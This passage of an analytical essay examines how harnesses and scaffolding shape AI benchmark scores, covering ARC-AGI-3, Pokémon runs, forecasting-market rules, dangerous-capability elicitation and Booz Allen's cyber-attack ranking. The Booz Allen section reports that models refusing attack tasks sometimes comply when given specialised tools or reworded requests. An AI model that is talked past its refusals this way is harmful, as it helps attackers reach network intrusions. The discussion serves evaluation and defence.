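| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Sol's gain of 16.6 points is compatible with the gain of 2.80 in the other study. Evo-Bench measures from a nearly empty harness, whereas Lehmann and Vahdati measure from one the model has already built. Much of the improvement Evo-Bench counts would have happened before Lehmann and Vahdati began measuring.

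Most of Sol's gain came from search. The reported scores imply that search counts for two-fifths of the total, so it contributed about 13 of the 16.6 points. The starting harness had no dedicated search tool, and Sol added tools for searching the web and cleaning up the pages it fetched. These tools were useful, but any programmer would have noticed that a search tool was missing. Sol gained only 3.2 points in office work, where the harness needed more specialised procedures.

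The choice of tasks probably makes the gains larger than they would be in ordinary work. Huang and colleagues removed tasks on which better harnesses didn't score higher, then favoured the tasks that responded most consistently to better harnesses. That is sensible for a test of harness design, but it means the 16.6 points aren't a typical gain. They also judged the tasks using harnesses produced by four models, three of which later took the top three places, so the selection may have favoured the kinds of improvement these models tend to make.

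### Carrying a harness over to new work

Evo-Bench draws its practice and test tasks from the same five benchmarks, so a harness can do well by being tuned to those benchmarks in particular. In other studies of automatically improved harnesses, results differ on how far the gains carry over, even within one benchmark. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) developed harnesses on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and chose among them with 10 more. On the remaining 34, the average score over three models was 63.2%, exactly the same as before. *Raven* (2026), however, cites experiments in which improved harnesses did better on unseen tasks from all seven benchmarks tried.

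Moving a harness to a different benchmark is riskier. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that gains on the original tasks can become losses on new ones. In secure programming tests reported in *Harmony Harness* (2026), a harness that an existing method, Meta-Harness, had tuned on one benchmark scored 36.7 on another, where the untuned harness scored 46.7. The paper's own method labels each change as general or specific to the benchmark and carries over only the general ones, which raised the score to 70.0. People had to design the procedure that prevented the loss, so a model working within it doesn't deserve all the credit for a harness that generalises.

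### Comparisons that would settle more

The easiest way to find out how much Berman's result depended on the public games would be to repeat the test on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize already has a score for Opus 5 on those games without tools, so the comparison would also give a proper estimate of what the computer added. If the model again scored above 90%, its familiarity with the public games would hardly matter. A much lower score would be harder to interpret, because the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

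Giving a finished, self-made harness to another model helps separate skill at building from skill at playing. Lehmann and Vahdati did this with several harnesses. Two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, scored 19 to 26 points below Sol when they played in Sol's harnesses, and only 1 to 6 points above their scores in their own, so Sol's harnesses evidently needed a strong player. Sol's skill as a player also couldn't make up for a bad harness. It barely scored in harnesses built by Claude Sonnet 5, about 25 points less than in its own. Because the effects of harness and player interact, it would be arbitrary to divide Sol's score between its building and its playing, even though the same model did both.

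Some self-made harnesses do help other models. *HarnessCompass* (2026) developed one for programming tasks with GPT-5.4 and gave it unchanged to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose from 70.0% to 73.8%. The gain is modest, but Sonnet had no part in building the harness, so at least some of the benefit was not specific to GPT-5.4.

Gains can be much larger when a model passes on knowledge of the same tasks. Bedi gave other models the manuals that GPT-5.6 had written while playing the public games, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 37.33% to 96.42%. Bedi argues that the manuals convey understanding rather than stored solutions, because Gemini still got stuck on the game with the most documentation. But an incomplete walkthrough would also leave Gemini stuck. The manuals described games that Gemini was about to play, so much of the credit for its higher score belongs to GPT-5.6. Testing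 the manuals on new games would show whether they contain anything more general.

The same test would work for the programs in Berman's run. Researchers could give a weaker model the programs that Opus 5 wrote for a game's early levels and have it play the later ones. If it did nearly as well as Opus 5, most of the ability would be in the programs by that point, and Opus 5 would deserve credit mainly for writing them. If it failed, choosing when to use and revise the programs must have been a large part of the achievement.

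Nobody seems to have tested people with the same computer tools as the models. ARC Prize could recruit programmers, give half of them Python and a searchable log of their moves, and allow everyone an hour per game. At the rate it paid its original testers, about $77 an hour before bonuses, ten people in each group playing ten games would cost roughly $15,000, less than any of Astra's twelve official runs, although experienced programmers would probably want more. If the programmers with Python needed far fewer moves than the others, part of the models' lead over the original testers would be due to the tools. If the two groups played about equally well, the objection that the original testers had no code interpreter would be much weaker.

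## How evaluators and forecasting questions decide what counts

People who run benchmarks, settle bets or assess dangerous abilities usually have to decide what counts before anyone has run the ideal experiment. Their written rules are good evidence of what they want to know. A forecaster may care only whether something happens by a certain date, while a government assessing a model needs to know what an attacker could do with it.

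Forecasting questions are especially revealing because someone eventually has to answer yes or no, and people who misjudged the rules lose money or points.

### What counted as beating Pokémon

On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the person who writes a question normally decides its outcome. The question *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* has unusually detailed rules about help. Its creator, Sketchy, allowed knowledge files, custom prompts and any number of attempts, but ruled out training on video games, hints about a specific obstacle during the run, and more than minimal help from ordinary software. Sketchy didn't define "minimal" but used Claude's route-finder as a yardstick, calling it "a little bit cheating" and saying that help roughly twice as bad might disqualify a run.

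When Gemini first finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, Julian Bradshaw argued that the run shouldn't count because Joel Zhang had changed the harness too much during it, for instance by adding the boulder helper. Sketchy agreed, but accepted the same helper in the second run because it had been there from the start. This standard makes sense for judging whether an agent can finish without being rescued, but it doesn't show how much of the puzzle-solving the main model did.

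The map of explored tiles caused a harder dispute, partly because it came with a calculated list of the tiles Gemini could reach. A trader called jack considered it the most notable help from ordinary software, but saw arguments on both sides about whether it broke the limit. On Discord, MrCheeze called the map about 100 times as much help as Claude's route-finder, arguing that no model could cross the Safari Zone without a map of where it had been. Bradshaw replied that the map was a kind of knowledge file because it filled in only as Gemini explored.

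MrCheeze had the better argument about how much the map helped. A knowledge file normally holds what the model chose to write down, but here ordinary software kept the record and worked out which tiles were reachable. Still, nobody could show that the map was more than "twice as bad" as a route-finder, because there was no way to measure how bad either was. Sketchy leaned towards accepting the map and ruled on 4 June, before Gemini had finished, that the run would count if Gemini received no further help. One trader reported two small changes during the run: the route-finder now waited for moving characters to get out of the way, and Joel Zhang had fixed a bug that marked some trees as impassable.

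The question resolved YES on 10 June. Sketchy conceded that some people might consider the map too much, but a trader who had bet based on the earlier ruling had already objected that it was too late to reconsider. The decision also affected bets on Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?*, where the answer that another model would beat the game under criteria like Sketchy's resolved YES too.

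Manifold's market *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* avoided the problem by allowing any scaffolding set up before the run. It resolved YES on 12 June 2025, and a commenter reported that OpenAI's o3 had beaten Red. Nobody on the page disputed the outcome because of o3's harness. But one trader had warned that such a race could become a contest in writing scaffolding, and another described the extreme case, a program that reads the game's random seed from memory and looks up the winning button presses. That program wouldn't qualify by itself because the rules required a language model, but a language model that only read out the listed presses might have.

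Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) instead named one project. Forecasters didn't have to define acceptable help, but they had to predict how David Hershey would change the harness as well as how good Claude would become. They estimated that Claude would finish after 31 December 2025, when the question was due to close. Claude finished in May 2026, with several new tools.

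### Questions about ARC-AGI

A question is easiest to resolve if only the winner of an official contest counts. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* used this rule and resolved NO on 5 December 2025. When traders discussed new GPT models, one asked what commercial models had to do with it. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, also used the contest result and excluded disqualified entries. But these questions test what teams can achieve under the contest's tight limits on computation, so a record set by a commercial model at the same time wouldn't affect the answer.

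A question on the betting site Polymarket, reproduced by Struct, was more permissive. A score of 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by 3 November 2025 would count from any team, as long as ARC Prize confirmed it. The rule didn't mention harnesses, so in effect ARC Prize would decide whether a score achieved with one counted.

Cost can also decide whether a result counts. An earlier Manifold question on the original ARC puzzles limited running costs to roughly $10,000 and excluded solutions that seemed heavily tuned to the test. A trader suggested that the question should resolve NO because o3 had passed the required 85% but had cost far more than the limit.

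The sharpest dispute over harnesses concerned Manifold's question *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. In February 2026, after trading had begun, the account running the question said a model could use a general scaffold such as Claude Code, but not one built for ARC, such as the startup Confluence Labs' scaffold. Confluence had reported 97.9% on the public puzzles. One trader complained that this changed the question and sold their shares. Another, eapache, called the distinction slightly incoherent. They argued that Confluence's software used a single model and did nothing fundamentally different from Claude Code, which also starts parallel subagents.

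The reply was that Confluence had clearly designed its scaffold for ARC, while Claude Code was made for general use. François Chollet later drew the same distinction for ARC-AGI-3, and it is workable. Eapache was right that nobody could draw it by counting agents, since it depends on what the developers built the software for. But traders needed to know about it before they bet.

Manifold's automatic summary then confused the rules further by adding that a model had to reach the score "without agents", which is hard to reconcile with permission to use Claude Code. The phrase probably came from "[snigus, not agents]", a tag the account's owner seems to have put on comments written without AI help.

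Two months later, while writing the rules for Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, eapache leaned towards excluding outside scaffolds, but admitted having argued the opposite before. The issue came up because Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 80% on the public games using a fairly simple harness. Eapache worried that accepting such entries would reward whichever lab submitted a harness for verification first. One trader answered that nobody could define scaffolding objectively, so the lab whose model first reached 50% should win unless the private games had leaked. Another wanted to follow the official leaderboard and credit the lab behind the underlying model.

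With the low threshold, this argument would not have mattered for GPT-6 Astra, which scored above 50% in both of ARC Prize's harnesses in results published in September.

Relying on a leaderboard has its own risk, because the organisers can change it. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* accepted only scores on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced the second-best human player with the median player as its baseline and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. The question's creator would have preferred the original rules, but ARC Prize doesn't publish the private results needed to recalculate the scores. The April changes raised scores by only about half a point, but the new harness that ARC Prize introduced in September raised Astra's by far more, and that increase would also have counted in any question that relied on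 the leaderboard.

Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* requires a model to reach the human baseline "as evaluated by the creators of the benchmark". Traders argued mostly about the baseline. One of them had used fewer moves than the baseline player over a whole game, 469 against 577, but scored only 76.6% because of a few slow levels. The answer may also depend on which harness counts, which the question doesn't specify. According to ARC Prize, Astra surpassed human parity on actions per level in the Provider Adapter, using 51.7% fewer than the human baseline. No leading model has come close to 100% in the Standard harness.

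Similar gaps can appear on ordinary exams. Orrery's *Will OpenAI’s Astra model debut with a Humanity’s Last Exam score* shows a Polymarket question about whether Astra's first listed score will be at least 60%. Only the accuracy displayed on the exam's official site counts, even if the model scores differently in other configurations. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 scored above 60% only with tools, so for a model of that strength, the result of the bet would depend on whether the site's listed score came from a test with tools.

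### One question with four wordings

Suppose someone had asked, "Will an AI score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 September 2026?" The answer depends on what the small print allows:

| Wording | Answer | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Any system on the public games | yes | Retrodict's self-reported 99.9% on 19 July |
| Any official result | yes | Astra's 99.9% in the Provider Adapter in September |
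| Standard harness only | no | Astra's best score there was 62.7% |
| General settings open to all users | yes | the adapter uses features that any OpenAI customer can turn on |

The first wording is the easiest to satisfy and the least informative. ARC Prize's program for replaying human moves could have met the threshold at the launch in March, though it's unclear whether the program counts as "an AI". A question writer can exclude it by requiring that a model choose the moves. ARC Prize also doesn't normally verify entries on its community leaderboard, so the person resolving the question has to decide whether to believe a self-reported score.

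The answer under the second wording depends on a decision by ARC Prize as much as on Astra. If the foundation had continued to publish only results from a minimal harness, Astra's official score would have been 62.7% and the answer would have been no. Someone forecasting in June had to predict a change in testing policy as well as the progress of models. Someone could also object that the run that scored 99.9% exceeded the foundation's own $10,000 cap. ARC Prize published it anyway, so the result is official, but a question with its own $10,000 limit would have resolved no.

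The answer is clearest under the Standard wording. It was still no in December, when the leading models' best reported score in that harness was 81.2%.

The fourth wording needs the most judgement. TNW describes the Provider Adapter as using documented features that any developer can call, much like those in OpenAI's July experiment. But a trader could read "open to all users" as applying to the model too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "is rolling out", which doesn't establish that everyone had access. The question writer should specify whether the settings, the model or both must be available by the deadline.

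All four answers would have been yes with a threshold of 60%, because Astra passed it even in the Standard harness. At 85%, one of them would change. A question writer who expects scores to vary by harness can make a dispute less likely by choosing a threshold well outside the likely range, though this may make the question too easy to be interesting.

### Why assessors of danger look for a good harness

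Ranking models fairly and estimating how dangerous they are require different tests. Suppose a model completes 10% of a simulated cyberattack in a minimal harness and 80% in one that a competent criminal could build in a week. A ranking can use the minimal harness as long as every model gets the same one. A danger estimate has to account for the 80% result, because the criminal will choose the more effective harness.

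The assessor wants to know the best result any realistic attacker could get from the model. Testers can't try every possible harness, so a measured score is only a lower bound on that result. A poor score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it.

METR's guidelines describe how to elicit a model's abilities. METR published them with a set of tasks and software as an early working draft for testing dangerous autonomous abilities. According to PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, testers begin with basic elicitation, look at how the model fails, then try to fix those failures to find out what abilities are within reach. They measure the model after some improvement because an attacker may also fine-tune it, change its prompts or otherwise modify it.

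Testers can put more effort into some models than others. Starace notes that in its work on time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and did less tuning for the others. METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. Lower bounds are sensible for assessing danger, but they make close comparisons between models less reliable.

Starace also cites a forecasting study that lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot, so an assessor who had seen only the first figure would have badly underestimated the model. The ranking of models may be more robust than their scores. In another study Starace cites, covering 33 harnesses and eight benchmarks, changing the harness made absolute scores harder to predict but left the ranking stable. Other comparisons have found reversals, but this result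 helps explain why a ranking from a plain harness can be useful even when all its scores are too low.

Token budgets affect results, as harnesses do. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It plots steps completed against tokens spent, up to 100 million per attempt, and shows the best and worst runs. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. The averages are better for comparing the models, but the three complete attacks matter more to a defender, since an attacker can keep trying.

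An assessor should still avoid blaming the model for everything the system does. If a harness contains a complete attack script, an attacker could use it with almost any model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, describes one way to measure a model's contribution. Novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps from a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. As in Northcott's definition of causal efficacy, the result depends on a stated alternative, which in this test is working without the model. For a cyberattack, the most useful alternative might be the same harness with a weaker model that anyone can download.

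### Booz Allen's ranking of attackers

In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen published *The Offensive Frontier*, a ranking that illustrates both kinds of test. Each of 18 models controlled an attacker's computer and tried to break into a realistic company network. The firm had them issue one command at a time, with no menu of tools or additional scaffolding, to measure the models' own ability.

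The overall score was the average of a score for finding software vulnerabilities and a score for getting through the stages of an intrusion. Claude Mythos came first with 80, while Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. But Booz Allen also reports that Claude Sonnet "rivaled" Mythos when paired with a harness built for attacks, and concludes that organisations should assess the whole system, not just the model.

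TNW's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* says the harness closed a 67-point gap between Sonnet and Mythos. But Booz Allen doesn't give a score for Sonnet with the harness, and "rivaled" may refer only to the intrusion. Without it, Sonnet scored 0 for finding vulnerabilities and 27 for the intrusion, while Mythos scored 74 and 86. If the harness had raised Sonnet's intrusion score to 86 without helping it find vulnerabilities, its overall score would have been 43, putting it fourth and 37 points behind Mythos.

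The comparison also used the harness with only one of the models. Mythos might have improved with it too, which would have preserved the order, so Booz Allen's result doesn't overturn the ranking of models under equal conditions. But the result does show that the ranking is a poor guide to which models are safe to ignore, which matters more to anyone defending a network.

Part of the harness's effect may have come from changing the model's willingness to attack. Booz Allen reports that a model may refuse a task but carry it out when given specialised tools or a different description of the work. An OpenAI model refused to help with a stealthy attack, but a version tuned for cybersecurity complied. (TNW reports that the first model refused because it had no credentials, but the refusal Booz Allen quotes was about stealing credentials.) A low score can therefore reflect a refusal that an attacker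 might get around. This may not be a general problem, since Starace cites a large study of safety benchmarks in which harnesses had little effect when the test format stayed the same.

Booz Allen sells defences against such attacks, as TNW points out, and has an interest in alarming results. The advice to test whole systems is sound, but the firm's own ranking doesn't yet follow it. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), updated on 28 October, ranks Claude Opus 5 first among 30 models, but still tests them without additional scaffolding. A second column showing each model's results in the same attack harness would be much more useful to defenders. The firm could start with the top five and a few models from the bottom.

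### Models and systems in European law

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems. Under the Act, a general-purpose model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A harness would normally be one of these components. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, while its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply to systems.

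This distinction assigns legal duties, not credit for a result. It also doesn't allow a model's developer to test only the bare model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to draw out as much of a model's capability as people misusing it could, and to test it with scaffolding and tools like those it is likely to have in use. A developer can therefore be responsible for risks that appear only when someone else adds software. A company that sells a model with subagents and tools already running on its servers also supplies much of the system.

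### Publishing the harness with the score

Zhang and colleagues propose that nobody should compare models on long tasks without disclosing the harness. They consider a comparison valid if evaluators either run every model in one specified harness, or deliberately vary the harness and report how much the scores change and how often two models swap ranks. They don't want to require a standard harness, because any design will suit some models better than others.

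The disclosure would cover how the harness builds the model's input, handles its tool calls and checks its output. The disputes over Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3 suggest several further items:

- the exact version of the harness and any changes made during the run
- instructions, examples or tools written for this particular test
- whether the harness retains reasoning, and how it shortens the history
- limits on time, tokens, cost and attempts
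- any human help after the start

ARC Prize already does much of this. It publishes its testing code, the settings for each model and replays of the games. It gives models no additional tools by default and promises to declare any it allows. Companies are often less careful in their announcements. OpenAI's launch page says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" but doesn't mention in that sentence that the harness was the Provider Adapter.

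Companies can reasonably decline to publish all of their harness code if it is valuable, but they should still describe what the harness does. A company can state that its agent has a route-finder or makes eight attempts without revealing how it built either. Encrypted reasoning and compaction are harder cases because outsiders can't inspect them at all. The company should at least give the feature's name and date so that others can run the same product. ARC Prize accepts this compromise for commercial models but requires outside teams to publish their full solution if they want a verified score. This is stricter on small teams, though ARC Prize also has less reason to trust their software.

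Cost is a stronger objection to testing several harnesses than to disclosure, since writing down the settings of a completed run costs almost nothing. Astra's 12 official runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $359,000 at list prices, including $240,000 for the Standard harness. Few evaluators can afford that for every model, but they could run a second harness on a sample of tasks, or at one level of reasoning effort, and still find out whether the harness makes a large difference.

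A disclosure can also be too vague to be useful. Anthropic called the harness for Fable 5's Pokémon run "minimal" without describing its memory. ARC Prize requires entries on its community leaderboard to be "general purpose", yet the list includes its own Human Intelligence Harness, which relies on human knowledge of the games. It would be more informative to publish the prompt, or at least to answer a specific question such as whether anyone wrote part of the prompt for this test.

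Published scores also need a revision history. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI attributed variation of a few points to differences in model version, harness and evaluation run. That may well be true, but readers can't tell which of these changed. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published score, which seems a modest requirement.

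Disclosure would at least let readers know which comparison to ask for, and other researchers could try to make it. Readers would still need that comparison to know how much the harness contributed. If an agent had a map, for example, they would need to see a run without one.

### Clauses for question writers

No single clause suits every forecast. These can be combined, and each has a cost:

- "Only the score that ARC Prize publishes for the Standard harness counts." This leaves little to argue about, but the question may resolve no long after ordinary customers can get the result with the provider's normal features.
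- "The official leaderboard decides, under the rules in force when this question opened." Forecasters don't have to guess how the rules will change. If the organisers stop publishing scores under the old rules, however, nobody may be able to resolve the question, so it needs a fallback, such as cancelling all bets.
- "The model may use any feature that its provider documents and offers to all customers, but no prompt, tool or example written for this benchmark." This comes closest to measuring what a customer can do with an unfamiliar task. It favours providers with better features, and the writer will have to rule on mixed cases, such as a general toolkit with a few instructions for the test.
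- "The harness may show a map of explored tiles but may not calculate routes." A list of permitted functions is much easier to apply than "minimal help" or "twice as bad". It can't anticipate every new tool, though, and a model may write its own route-finder, so the clause should also state whether self-made tools count.
- "Nobody may change the prompts or software after the run starts, except to repair a fault that would affect any player." This prevents developers from rescuing a stuck model. The exception still requires judgement, as the repair to the impassable trees in Gemini's second run illustrates, and without it a trivial bug could ruin a run lasting hundreds of hours.
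- "The run must cost less than $10,000 at public prices, including failed attempts." A cap excludes results that depend on enormous numbers of retries. It can also exclude the first real demonstration of an ability, and it is hard to apply to an unreleased model with no public price.
- "The creator will rule on a named run within a week of a request, and the ruling is final." Traders then know where they stand before the result comes in. The creator may have to decide before anyone understands the harness properly, and can't correct the mistake later without being unfair to people who relied on the ruling.
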